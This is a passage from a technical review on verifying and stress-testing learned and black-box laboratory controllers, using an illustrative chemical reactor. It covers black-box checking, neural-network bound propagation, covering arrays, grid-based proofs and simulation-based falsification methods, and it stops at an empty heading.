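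4. If the model keeps the rule, the tester compares the model with the real controller. Any difference sends the process back to the first step.

A sealed dosing controller might have four possible inputs: "cool", "hot", "stirrer on" and "stirrer off". The first model might have two states, one for stirrer on and one for stirrer off, and dose only when the stirrer is on. But in the real controller, two "hot" readings in a row might erase the record that the stirrer is off. After "stirrer off, hot, hot, cool", it would start dosing, which breaks rule 2. The model satisfies the rule, so only the comparison in step 4 can reveal the fault.

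That comparison is called a conformance test, and the proof depends on it. Peled and colleagues use a test by Vasilevskii and Chow. Let $l$ be the number of states in the model, $p$ the number of possible inputs, and $n$ the assumed maximum number of states in the real controller. For each state in the model, the tester resets the controller, drives it to that state, and tries every sequence of up to $n-l+1$ inputs, followed by inputs that distinguish the model's states from each other. The dosing fault requires one state that the model lacks, so a test with $n = 3$ finds it. Starting from "stirrer off", the sequence "hot, hot" followed by "cool" gives the wrong response.

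If the assumed limit is right and the controller passes, it must behave like the model on every input sequence, so the result of the model check is a proof about the controller. But the cost of the test grows in proportion to

$$l^2\, n\, p^{\,n-l+1}.$$

For a model with eight states and four inputs, allowing for two hidden states requires trying 4³ = 64 full-length sequences from each state, and allowing for ten requires 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million.

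Peled and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Their example is a combination lock, a machine in which one correct input at each state leads towards the fault and any other input leads back to the start. With four possible inputs and eleven states, only one of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) ten-input sequences reaches the fault. A simulator running a thousand sequences per second could try them all in about 17 minutes, but a real reactor, at an hour per sequence, would take about 120 years. With 21 states, even the simulator would need about 35 years.

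Most machines are easier to test than combination locks. The same paper shows that for almost all randomly constructed machines, a test whose length grows only polynomially with the machine's size finds an error if there is one. This helps with finding faults but does little to prove there are none. Real controllers are not built at random, and the faults that survive ordinary testing are likely to be those that need an unusual series of events. Confirming that no fault exists still takes exponential time, even for a typical machine.

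Learned controllers can be hard to test this way. The method requires a known list of inputs, a reliable reset, and a controller that always responds to the same sequence of inputs in the same way. A language model that samples its text at random fails the last condition, and a supplier may change the model during the test. Neural networks without memory have just one internal state, because their output depends only on the current input. The exponent is therefore not a problem, but the number of inputs is enormous. Three sensors with 100 distinguishable levels each give a million possible inputs.

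The limit $n$ is the hardest assumption to justify, because nobody can count the states of a controller they cannot inspect. Without a limit, Peled and colleagues recommend running the method for as long as time allows. If it finds no violation, either the controller is correct or both its size and the shortest violating sequence exceed a bound that grows with the running time.

### How black-box checking performs

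Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested black-box checking on 77 models of real communication software and embedded controllers. They call assumptions such as a known state limit "typically unrealistic" and treat the method as a way to find bugs quickly. Checking every intermediate model against the rules found violations with, on average, 3.4% of the queries needed when waiting for a complete model. For one controller with 3,966 states, models averaging 29 states were enough to reveal violations of five of its 17 properties.

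The hardest group was 30 controllers from a 2019 competition, based on software from the chip-equipment maker ASML. For these, Pellen and colleagues capped each comparison at a million test queries and found 94% of the violated safety properties. They missed the other 6%, so a search that stops early can find no violation even when one exists. Laboratory equipment would probably be harder still to check, since all 77 systems were deterministic, had finite lists of inputs, and ran as fast simulations.

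*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) extended the method to systems with continuous physical behaviour. The main change is in step 4. Random comparisons rarely hit a fault that occupies a small part of the input space, so Waga uses the margin to steer them towards violations. A genetic algorithm keeps the input sequences with the smallest margins, alters and recombines them, and tests again.

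Waga tested this method on a simulated automatic car transmission. In one group of nine related rules, it found violations of 6.9 rules on average, while Breach, an established tool that searches for violations without building a model, found violations of 2.6. The two tied on most other groups, and Breach was much faster on one.

The models were less accurate as descriptions of the transmission. Waga took ten that the method had built while checking one group of rules and used them to look for violations of four new rules. They predicted 34 violations, of which only five were real, although the others came close to breaking the rules. The method had also restricted the throttle and brake to fully on or fully off. A proof about such a model would not cover intermediate pedal positions, just as a model of the reactor with the pump only "off" or "full" would not cover slow dosing. Waga notes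 that the assumptions needed for proof fail in most physical applications and uses the method only for testing.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) covers controllers that behave randomly. It replaces the finite-state machine with a Markov decision process, in which each input can lead to several next states with stated probabilities. The model checker then finds the strategy for choosing inputs that makes a given outcome most likely, and calculates the outcome's probability under that strategy. If the outcome is a rule violation, this probability is the controller's failure rate under the worst series of events the model allows. The tester runs the strategy repeatedly on the real system and uses a statistical test to check whether the observed frequency matches the calculated probability.

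An earlier method by Aichernig and Tappler mostly repeated the best strategy found so far and often got stuck on a poor one. Shijubo and colleagues explore more systematically, and their estimates were usually close to the true values in their experiments. Their method suits language-model controllers better than the original method does, but it produces only an estimate. It also stops when it finds no more differences between the model and the system, which doesn't show that none exist.

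### Bounding a neural network's output

Anyone who has a network's weights can use them instead of guessing at hidden states. The basic method takes a range of inputs and calculates a range that must contain every resulting output.

Suppose a tiny network controls the example reactor's pump. It receives $x$, the temperature in degrees above 70 °C, and calculates two intermediate values, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-5)$. The dosing rate is

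$$u = \max(0,\; 0.10 - 0.04\,h_1 + 0.03\,h_2).$$

An engineer wants to prove that the pump is off at every temperature from 75 to 80 °C, where $x$ lies between 5 and 10. In that range $h_1$ lies between 5 and 10, and $h_2$ between 0 and 5. Combining the worst values, $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 5$, gives a dosing rate of up to 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.05 mol/min, so the proof fails. But these values can't occur together, because $h_1$ is 5 only at 75 °C and $h_2$ is 5 only at 80 °C.

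One remedy is to split the range at 77.5 °C and bound each half separately. The expression inside the outer maximum is then at most −0.025 in the lower half and −0.05 in the upper half, so the pump is off in both. The other is to carry $h_1$ and $h_2$ through the calculation as formulas in $x$. Their sum simplifies to $-0.05 - 0.01x$, which is negative throughout the range. Either way, the result covers every temperature in the range, including those that would fall between the points of a test grid.

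Modern tools combine the two remedies. α,β-CROWN, which won the main verification competition in 2025 and 2026, passes linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem and tries again. For smaller networks, it can also turn the question into an optimisation problem for a conventional solver.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked thirteen tools. In both years, the time limits for a set could total at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes per question for a set of 100, and the most powerful graphics card available had 24 GB of memory. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost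 150.

The problem sets included ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each, and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Brandner and Lucia's reactor controllers are smaller than the ACAS Xu networks, so existing tools can readily answer questions about their outputs. VGG-16 is weaker evidence that large controllers can be checked, because checks on image networks typically test whether the answer stays the same under small changes to one picture, which is much narrower than a safety rule.

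Even a correct calculation may not match the running program exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with rounded numbers, so the result of a borderline case can depend on the software version or the order of additions. The 2026 rules therefore became stricter about what counts as a genuine violation. Engineers can usually allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as a peak temperature of 79.9 °C where the limit is 80 °C.

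### From one output to a whole batch

The pump proof covers a single decision, but Rule 1 applies to a whole batch, in which each decision changes the network's next temperature reading. Kaulen and colleagues distinguish open-loop verification, which covers only the network's outputs, from closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a changing system. The competition tests open-loop verification.

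The usual closed-loop method is reachability analysis. The analyst starts with a set of possible plant states, bounds the network's output over that set, uses the plant equations to calculate where the plant could be a moment later, and repeats. If no set along the way contains a forbidden state, the rule holds for every state in the starting set.

Errors in the calculated temperature range can build up quickly. Suppose the tiny network controls the reactor at full cooling, with reagent that reacts at once and a starting temperature between 70 and 72 °C. The dosing rate then lies between 0.02 and 0.10 mol/min, so the temperature changes by between −2 and +2 K/min. A simple calculation puts the temperature after 15 seconds between 69.5 and 72.5 °C, a range of 3 K. But a vessel starting at 70 °C actually warms to 70.5 °C, and one starting at 72 °C cools to 71.5 °C, so the true range has narrowed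 from 2 K to 1 K.

The simple calculation leaves out the link between high dosing and low temperature, so its upper bound on the temperature rises by 0.5 K each time the analyst repeats it. The bound passes 80 °C at the seventeenth step, just over four minutes into a batch that would actually settle at 71 °C. The calculation never misses a violation, but here it produces a false alarm.

Better tools track how the quantities depend on each other. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, represents the sets as zonotopes, a kind of symmetrical polytope that preserves linear relationships. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses a related representation called star sets. *Verisig 2.0*, cited in the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), uses Taylor models, which are polynomials with a bound on their error. A closed-loop proof is realistic for a reactor with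 a handful of measured quantities and a small network. The analyst must still supply starting ranges for quantities that no sensor measures, such as unreacted reagent, and wide ranges may make the proof fail.

### Why vision-language-action models are harder

LabVLA has about five billion weights, some 36 times as many as VGG-16, but faster computers would solve only part of the problem.

Image inputs are one obstacle to proof. A tool can cut the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs in half and check the resulting 32 boxes. Even a 224 × 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, and halving the range of each would produce 2^150,528 boxes, far too many to check. It is also unclear which images a proof should cover. "Temperature between 75 and 80 °C" defines a set exactly, but nobody has a formula for all the images that show a full beaker under any lighting and from any angle. A proof can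 cover small changes to one photograph, but those include almost none of the images that show a full beaker.

LabVLA refines random noise into movements through ten successive network calculations, so an analyst also has to bound all ten and allow for every possible starting noise. A closed-loop proof would then need a model that predicts the camera image after each movement and a geometric model of the arm and the liquid.

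α,β-CROWN supports transformers, the type of network on which most of these models are built, so the architecture alone does not rule out a proof. For larger networks, NNV offers conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates its bounds on sample runs. It scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. *Safe-SDL* similarly judges neural-network verification to be limited for large planning models. For now, it is far more practical to put a proven gate in front of a vision-language-action model than to prove anything about the model itself.

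### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that AI systems in critical roles should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can audit. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm. Part of the argument is that testing is weak, since a capable system can meet situations that no tester thought of.

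The main objection is that the proof holds only for the world model. Dantas and colleagues warn in their review of language-model agents that verification can operate on inaccurate formal models. The gate described earlier keeps the example reactor at or below 80 °C if each mole of reagent releases 100 kJ. Suppose each mole really releases 120 kJ, and the gate calculates the cooling-failure temperature from the amount dosed and the heat removed. The proof contains no mistake, but after one mole the calculated temperature is 10 K too low. The gate will still allow dosing until the calculated temperature reaches 78.3 °C, at which point a cooling failure would really heat the vessel to at least 88 °C.

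Dalrymple and colleagues already concede the point, because their definition requires a proof only relative to the world model. A defender of the framework could add that every other kind of evidence has the same weakness. A record of 1,000 safe batches supports a prediction about the next batch only if the chemistry stays the same, an assumption that a test report may leave out. A proof has to include its assumptions about the chemistry, so a chemist can dispute the figure of 100 kJ before anyone runs the reactor.

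A stronger reply is to prove safety for a range of models. If the gate assumes 120 kJ/mol, its guarantee holds for every value up to 120. This slows the work, because at full cooling the gate would allow sustained dosing of only 0.05 mol/min instead of 0.06, even if the true value is 100. The method handles uncertain numbers well, but it does not help if the model leaves out a whole reaction, such as one that produces gas.

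The laboratory can also compare the model with measurements while the equipment runs, and stop if they disagree. With reagent that reacts at once, full dosing and full cooling, the vessel should warm by 2 K/min. If the reaction releases 120 kJ/mol, it would warm by 3 K/min, and a decent thermometer would show the difference within a minute. This check protects best against errors that can be detected early, because if unreacted reagent builds up first, the warning may come too late.

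Much of the disagreement is about where the remaining risk lies. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a violation to one in a million per batch if the model is right, but chemists think there is a 1% chance that the model omits an important reaction. The overall bound is then about 1%, and improving the proof to one in a billion would hardly change it. Money would be better spent on calorimetry, which measures the heat of a reaction directly, or on a pressure sensor.

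The case for guarantees is therefore stronger in some parts of a laboratory than in others. It is good for doors, stirrers and arms, which behave in much the same way from one experiment to the next and whose rules depend on facts that sensors can check. It is also good for a reaction that the laboratory has measured and repeats every day. It is weaker when a self-driving laboratory searches for new reactions. The laboratory then deliberately chooses experiments whose results nobody can yet predict, so its world model is least reliable for the experiments where it would be most useful.

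## Exhaustive and combinatorial scenario testing

Engineers can also check a controller by running it, usually in a simulator because some tests would cause accidents on real equipment. They do not need to know the controller's weights or guess its internal states, but a simulated test, like a proof, depends on a model of the plant.

Exhaustive testing means running every case, but people define cases differently. A case can be a sequence of commands, a combination of settings, or a cell in a grid laid over continuous quantities such as temperature.

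### Every sequence of commands

The example reactor, whose figures are all illustrative, accepts twelve commands. A simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second would take roughly two years to try all 12¹⁰ (about 6.2 × 10¹⁰) sequences of ten commands, and about 120 billion years to try all sequences of twenty.

In these runs the tester chooses the commands, so they test the plant and any gate in front of it. To test a particular controller, the tester chooses events, such as a stalled stirrer or a jump in a sensor reading, and lets the controller respond. The number of cases grows just as fast. Twelve possible events at each of ten steps again give 6.2 × 10¹⁰ cases.

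The model checker described earlier needed only 3,072 cases for sequences of any length, because it checked one step from each state and ignored how the equipment got there. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a similar shortcut for simulated cars. It assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, so it can calculate a probability of failure for each state instead of each run. Its grid gives each car 900 states, so two cars have 810,000 joint states, which is manageable. Five cars have about 5.9 × 10¹⁴, so for larger scenes the method analyses the cars in pairs and approximates the rest.

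The shortcut fails if the controller has memory, since two runs can reach the same plant state with different memories. The gate model had 256 states, so a controller that reacts only to the current state needs 256 tests, but one that also reacts to the previous two states needs up to 256³, or about 16.8 million. A language model that rereads the whole batch record before each command could respond differently to every history.

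A controller that uses random sampling can pass a scenario and later fail the same one. If it sends a forbidden command in 1% of runs of some scenario, a hundred runs of that scenario have a 37% chance of missing the fault. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes runs repeatable. But the seed then becomes another input to test, and a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values.

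### Every combination of settings

Testers usually describe scenarios with a short list of factors and a few levels of each. For the example reactor, ten factors might be the starting temperature, cooling capacity, heat of reaction, reaction speed, reagent concentration, pump error, temperature-sensor error, sensor delay, and the start time and duration of a stirrer stall.

At four levels each, these ten factors have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A fast simulator can run them all in under 18 minutes, so a laboratory that has one should test every combination. If each run takes ten seconds, perhaps because the simulator has to render camera images, the same test takes about four months.

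A covering array is a much shorter list of runs. A pairwise array includes every combination of levels of any two factors in at least one run, a three-way array does the same for any three factors, and so on. For four on-or-off factors, the smallest pairwise array has five runs instead of 16, according to Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*. With four possible faults in the example laboratory, it could look like this:

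| Run | Cooling fails | Stirrer stalls | Temperature sensor sticks | Door sensor sticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no", but no run has exactly one fault. A controller that shuts down whenever the stirrer stalls or the door sensor sticks could pass all five runs and still respond badly when only the cooling fails. A three-way array needs at least eight runs. The eight runs with an odd number of faults form such an array, and four of them have exactly one fault.

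For ten factors at four levels, a pairwise array needs at least 16 runs, because any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. The smallest array that Colbourn and colleagues list has 24 runs, and their tables give a lower bound of 19. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the standard online tables of best known sizes disappeared in 2025 after Charles Colbourn retired, although archived copies remain.

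The sizes below are the smallest that Colbourn and colleagues listed in 2010 for ten factors at four levels. Later searches may have reduced some of them.

| Combinations covered | Runs | Time at one hour per run |
|---|---|---|
| Any two factors | 24 | 1 day |
| Any three | 112 | 5 days |
| Any four | 508 | 3 weeks |
| Any five | 2,044 | 12 weeks |
| Any six | 11,197 | 1.3 years |
| All ten | 1,048,576 | 120 years |

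An array may include a combination of settings that the equipment cannot produce. Testers can't just delete that run, because some of the 45 pairs of settings it covers may not appear in any other run. They have to rebuild the array without the impossible combination.

### Interactions in real software faults

Whether a four-way array is enough depends on how many factors must combine to trigger a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure took four conditions to trigger. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none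 took more than six.

Kuhn and colleagues found that failures in the released products were easier to trigger than those in the systems under development. They found no sign that faults surviving until release needed rarer combinations.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the interaction rule. It describes four-way to six-way testing as "effectively exhaustive" but acknowledges that such testing is not guaranteed to find every defect. An older summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

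There is good reason to doubt that the rule carries over to learned controllers. Programmers write conditions that involve only a few variables, such as "if the stirrer is off and the pump is on", which helps explain why few variables trigger the faults. A neural network typically sums weighted contributions from all its inputs, so many small deviations can together push the sum over a threshold.

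Deviations can add up in the plant in the same way. Suppose the example reactor normally peaks at 60 °C, and each of the ten factors adds 2.2 K at its worst level and nothing at the other three. The peak is 79.8 °C with nine factors at their worst and 82 °C with all ten, so only one of the 1,048,576 combinations breaks rule 1. A six-way array with 11,197 runs includes every combination of six worst levels, but if its other settings are effectively random, it has only about a 1% chance of including all ten in one run. If testers recorded the margin of each run, they could see that each factor at its worst level reduces it by 2.2 K and predict the violation without running that combination, although a learned controller may not respond so regularly.

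Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and other programs that depend on sequences of events. Laboratory controllers are such programs. Treating the time and length of a stall as factors captures one simple sequence, but not a stall followed by a restart, a second stall and a sensor fault.

The closest case in their paper is the Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that made its planner produce incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. This is weak evidence about learned controllers because the Remote Agent was an expert system, but it suggests that pairwise testing is not enough for autonomous equipment.

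A laboratory with a fast simulator can run all 1,048,576 combinations on its own controller and count how many factors must combine to cause each failure. If no failure requires more than three, a three-way array is a reasonable choice for the slower tests on real equipment. Retraining the controller could change these results, so the laboratory should repeat the full simulated test for each new version.

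### When a grid covers the gaps between its points

Covering arrays test each factor at a few separate levels, but a starting temperature can take any value. A test at 60 °C supports a claim about 61 °C only if the controller behaves similarly at both. A limit on how quickly the margin can change with temperature defines "similarly" precisely.

Rescale each factor so that its range runs from 0 to 1, and let $m(x)$ be the margin of rule 1 in scenario $x$. Suppose the margin changes by at most 10 K even if every factor moves across its whole range at once, and by proportionally less for smaller moves:

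$$|m(x) - m(y)| \le 10 \,\max_i |x_i - y_i| .$$

A tester can divide each range into ten equal parts and run the controller at the centre of every cell. Every scenario is then within 0.05 of its cell's centre in each factor, so its margin is within 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 K of the tested margin. If every tested margin exceeds 0.5 K, the rule holds in every scenario in the space. Five factors need 10⁵ = 100,000 runs, which take less than two minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Ten factors need 10¹⁰ runs, which take almost four months at the same rate.

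A controller that stays further below the 80 °C limit needs far fewer test runs than one that operates close to it. If every tested margin exceeds 1 K, five parts per factor are enough, and ten factors need 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, runs. These take less than three hours.

The calculation also changes if the 10 K limit applies to each factor varied on its own, because the effects can add up when several factors vary together. With five factors, the margin at the corner of a cell could then differ from the tested margin by up to 2.5 K. Keeping the difference to 0.5 K would take 50 parts per factor, or 312.5 million runs. Ten factors would need 100 parts each, or 10²⁰ runs, which is too many to carry out.

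The result is a proof only if someone has proved the limit. Engineers can sometimes calculate a proven limit when the network is small, its weights are known and the plant model is simple. For a black box, they can only estimate the limit, usually from the largest change between neighbouring tests. The true maximum can't be lower than that estimate but can be much higher, because the margin may change sharply between two tested points.

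Suppose a controller chooses between two recipes based on the starting temperature, which ranges from 50 to 70 °C. The slow recipe doses at 0.06 mol/min, and the fast one doses at 0.10 mol/min for ten minutes. With full cooling and reagent that reacts at once, the slow recipe keeps the temperature steady. Tests every 2 °C from 51 to 69 °C all produce the slow recipe, with margins that fall evenly from 29 K to 11 K. These results give an estimated limit of 1 K change in margin per kelvin of starting temperature, which suggests that no scenario has a margin below 10 K.

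But the trained controller may pick the fast recipe in a narrow range of starting temperatures, from 61.2 to 61.4 °C. The vessel then warms by 20 K and exceeds 81 °C. A grid ten times finer would catch this range but could miss a narrower one. At the edge of the range, an arbitrarily small change in starting temperature reduces the margin by 20 K, so there is no finite limit to estimate on how fast the margin changes with temperature.

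Abrupt switches like this are common. Any controller that chooses among twelve separate commands, or writes a protocol in words, has to switch from one output to another somewhere. Engineers can lay a separate grid over each region if they know where the switches are, but they generally don't know this for an opaque controller.

Switches matter less if the controller updates its decision often. If it chose the dosing rate every 10 seconds, the fast rate would warm the vessel by a third of a degree, moving it out of the strip, and the controller would return to the slow rate. The danger is greatest for controllers that fix a long course of action in advance, such as a language model that writes the protocol for a whole batch.

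### Coverage measures

When testers cannot finish a grid or an array, they can report how much they covered. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes measuring the share of two-way, three-way and higher combinations that a set of tests includes, and using the untested share as a guide to the remaining risk. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes coverage measures for continuous quantities and a probability-based approach that uses random runs.

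| Measure | What it reports | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Combination coverage | Share of two-way, three-way or higher combinations tested | Combinations of more factors, and values between levels |
| Dispersion | Size of the largest untested gap | Abrupt changes inside smaller gaps |
| Average dispersion | Typical distance from a grid point to the nearest test | One large gap |
| Star discrepancy | How unevenly the tests are spread | Small regions with no tests |
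| State-space coverage | Share of plant states that the runs visited | Different controller memories in the same plant state |

The 24-run array for ten factors covers all 720 pairs of settings, but at most 2,880 of the 7,680 three-way combinations (38%). It is still a better choice than 24 random runs, which would cover about 79% of the pairs on average.

The grid proof needs the grid's dispersion, which is 0.05 for the ten-part grid, and multiplies it by 10 K. Corso and colleagues note that dispersion is hard to calculate with many factors, so testers may use an average over grid points instead. That average can hide a serious gap. In the five-factor grid, 1,000 of the 100,000 points combine the highest starting temperature with the weakest cooling. Testers who ran all the other points would score 99% without trying that combination.

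Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the tests and its share of the space. It reveals clustered tests, but leaving the strip from 61.2 to 61.4 °C empty creates a difference of only one percentage point, because the strip is 1% of the range.

State-space coverage is useful for long batches, where the possible sequences of disturbances are too numerous to measure. Full coverage may be impossible, since a good controller should never let the reactor reach 90 °C. Testers can instead stop when new runs add little coverage, though this may mean either that they have reached almost every state the plant can reach or that the new runs are too similar to the old ones.

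All these scores also depend on which quantities the testers chose to measure. If nobody listed reagent purity as a factor, a set of tests could score 100% for combination coverage while using only one grade of reagent.

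## Searching simulations for rule violations

A coverage score gives every untested scenario the same weight, but testers can also use earlier results to focus on scenarios in which the controller comes close to breaking a rule. The survey by Corso and colleagues distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario that breaks a rule. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable violation, so it needs a probability for each disturbance. Failure-probability estimation measures how often violations occur overall and needs its own statistical methods. The first two tasks are searches, and many algorithms can do both.

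### How falsification works

A falsification tool repeats a short loop:

1. Choose a scenario, such as a starting temperature and a level of cooling.
2. Simulate the controller and the plant in that scenario.
3. Calculate the margin, which shows how far the run was from breaking the rule.
4. Let an optimiser use all the margins so far to choose the next scenario.
5. Stop when a margin is negative or the budget runs out.

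The figures for the example reactor are all illustrative. Suppose its controller doses at the maximum rate for three minutes, starting at 70 °C, the reagent reacts immediately, and the tester varies only the cooling.

| Cooling | Heat removed | Warming | Peak temperature | Margin of rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 kJ/min | 2 K/min | 76 °C | 4 K |
| 75% | 4.5 kJ/min | 2.75 K/min | 78.25 °C | 1.75 K |
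| 50% | 3 kJ/min | 3.5 K/min | 80.5 °C | −0.5 K |

After two runs, the optimiser can calculate that losing a quarter of the cooling reduces the margin by 2.25 K. If that trend continues, the margin reaches zero at about 56% cooling, so 50% is a sensible next choice. The third run breaks the rule and the search stops. An engineer can rerun this specific scenario, and finding it required no knowledge of how the controller works.

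All three runs also break rule 3. Even with full cooling, the vessel passes 75 °C after two and a half minutes, and the pump then runs for another 30 seconds instead of stopping within 10. A tester who calculated only the margin of rule 1 would have recorded the first run as safe. Software should therefore check every rule on every trace, not only the rule used to guide the search.

### Choosing the next scenario

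Evolutionary search, which includes the genetic algorithm in Waga's tool, recombines and alters the scenarios with the smallest margins. For the reactor, a scenario could be a list of cooling levels, one for each minute, and the search could make a new scenario by joining the start of one list to the end of another. According to the survey, these methods are not guaranteed to converge on the worst case, but they can work well when there are very many possible inputs.

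Bayesian optimisation fits a fast statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the margins measured so far. For each untested scenario, the model gives a predicted margin and an uncertainty. The program then picks a scenario where a low margin is plausible because the prediction is low or the uncertainty is large. The method suits slow simulators and can handle controllers that respond differently each time.

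*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a Bayesian method that needs only a pass or fail result from each run. It uses a model fitted to earlier runs to choose new scenarios where the model's predictions are uncertain, where they lie near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, or where failures seem likely. The time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes each fit take eight times as long.

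Tree search builds a scenario one disturbance at a time. Suppose the cooling can be at 100%, 75% or 50% in each of the three minutes of dosing, which gives 27 scenarios. Only one, 50% throughout, takes the reactor above 80 °C. The next-highest peak is 79.75 °C. A tree search tries a few continuations of each first-minute setting, then uses more of its runs on the branches that led to the smallest margins below 80 °C.

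Searching simulations for rule violations is most efficient when the simulator can restart from a saved state. If the controller has memory, the tester has to restore the memory too. A laboratory cannot save the internal state of a commercial language model, and replaying the same conversation may produce different commands.

Adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure, can use tree search or reinforcement learning.

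| Method | What it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | A margin for each complete run | Slow simulators, because it can take many runs |
| Bayesian optimisation | A margin or a pass/fail result, and similar results for similar scenarios | Scenarios with many factors, and searches with many thousands of runs |
| Tree search | Control over the disturbance at each step, and ideally a way to restart from a saved state | Long batches, because the tree grows too large |
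| Adaptive stress testing | Control over each step, and a probability for each disturbance | Wrong probabilities, and failures unlike the most likely one |

### The most likely failure

Falsification may return a scenario that will almost never happen, such as a complete loss of cooling while two sensors are stuck. Engineers usually want to fix more likely failures first.

Suppose the reactor's cooling drops to 50% in one batch in 1,000 and to 75% in one batch in 20, and the pump independently delivers 20% too much in one batch in 20. Halving the cooling breaks rule 1 during the three minutes of full dosing. Cooling at 75% leaves a margin of 1.75 K, and the pump error alone leaves 1 K. But if both of these smaller faults occur, the reaction releases 12 kJ/min, the jacket removes 4.5 kJ/min, and the vessel reaches 81.25 °C. This combination is the most likely failure, although neither fault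 causes a failure alone. Its chance is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400, which is two and a half times the chance of halved cooling.

Adaptive stress testing searches for combinations of disturbances that lead to a rule violation. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. It receives a penalty if the run ends without a violation. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

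Corso and colleagues use such probabilities in their study of simulated driving. At each time step, another car behaves normally with probability 0.976, slows moderately with probability 0.01, and slows sharply with probability 0.001. Ten normal steps would score about −0.2, while nine normal steps and one sharp slowdown would score about −7.1. If the sharp slowdown causes a crash, the penalty for a safe run has to exceed 6.9, or the algorithm will score best by having the other car behave normally throughout.

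The driving study did not use real driving data to set these probabilities, and laboratories may have little data on their own faults. In the reactor example, if the cooling actually dropped to 50% in one batch in 200, that drop would become the most likely failure. According to the driving study, adaptive stress testing may also not explore the full range of failures. Fixing the most likely failure and searching again helps, but retraining a learned controller to fix one failure can introduce others.

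### When the margin misleads the search

Some margins are the same for every run that keeps the rule, so they can't guide the optimiser towards a violation. For example, Rule 4 forbids the arm from entering an instrument whose door is closed. If software records only whether the arm is inside or outside and whether the door is open or closed, a run in which the arm stopped 1 cm from the closed door has the same margin as one in which it never left its base. Engineers can fix this by using the distance between the gripper and the closed door instead.

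A smoothly varying margin can also lead an optimiser away from a fault. In the earlier two-recipe example, the controller wrongly picked the fast recipe at starting temperatures from 61.2 to 61.4 °C. Everywhere else, the margin fell steadily as the starting temperature rose towards 70 °C, so an optimiser would move towards 70 °C and probably miss the fault. A random starting temperature between 50 and 70 °C has a 1% chance of falling in the faulty range, so 300 random runs would find the fault about 95% of the time. Reserving part of the budget for random tests is therefore worthwhile.

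Violations are also hard to find when a rule combines quantities on different scales. One rule in a standard car benchmark requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 50 for the first eight seconds. To break it, the search has to keep the engine slow while making the car fast. If the engine peaks at 3,500 revolutions per minute, the margin is 500 at almost any car speed, so changes in car speed don't guide the optimiser until the engine's peak has fallen nearly to 3,000. A tool called ForeSee avoids comparing the two quantities by using tree search to choose which part of the rule to work on, then optimising the margin of that part alone.

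Long batches have too many possible scenarios to test them all. With three possible cooling levels in each minute, a one-hour batch has 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸. Las Vegas tree search, another method in the survey, favours long, extreme disturbances before trying shorter, milder ones. For the reactor, it might start with no cooling for the whole hour. This is efficient if bigger disturbances are more dangerous. But a controller may have learned to shut down when cooling fails completely and to keep dosing when half of it remains, in which case the early tests would miss the danger.

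### The ARCH-COMP results

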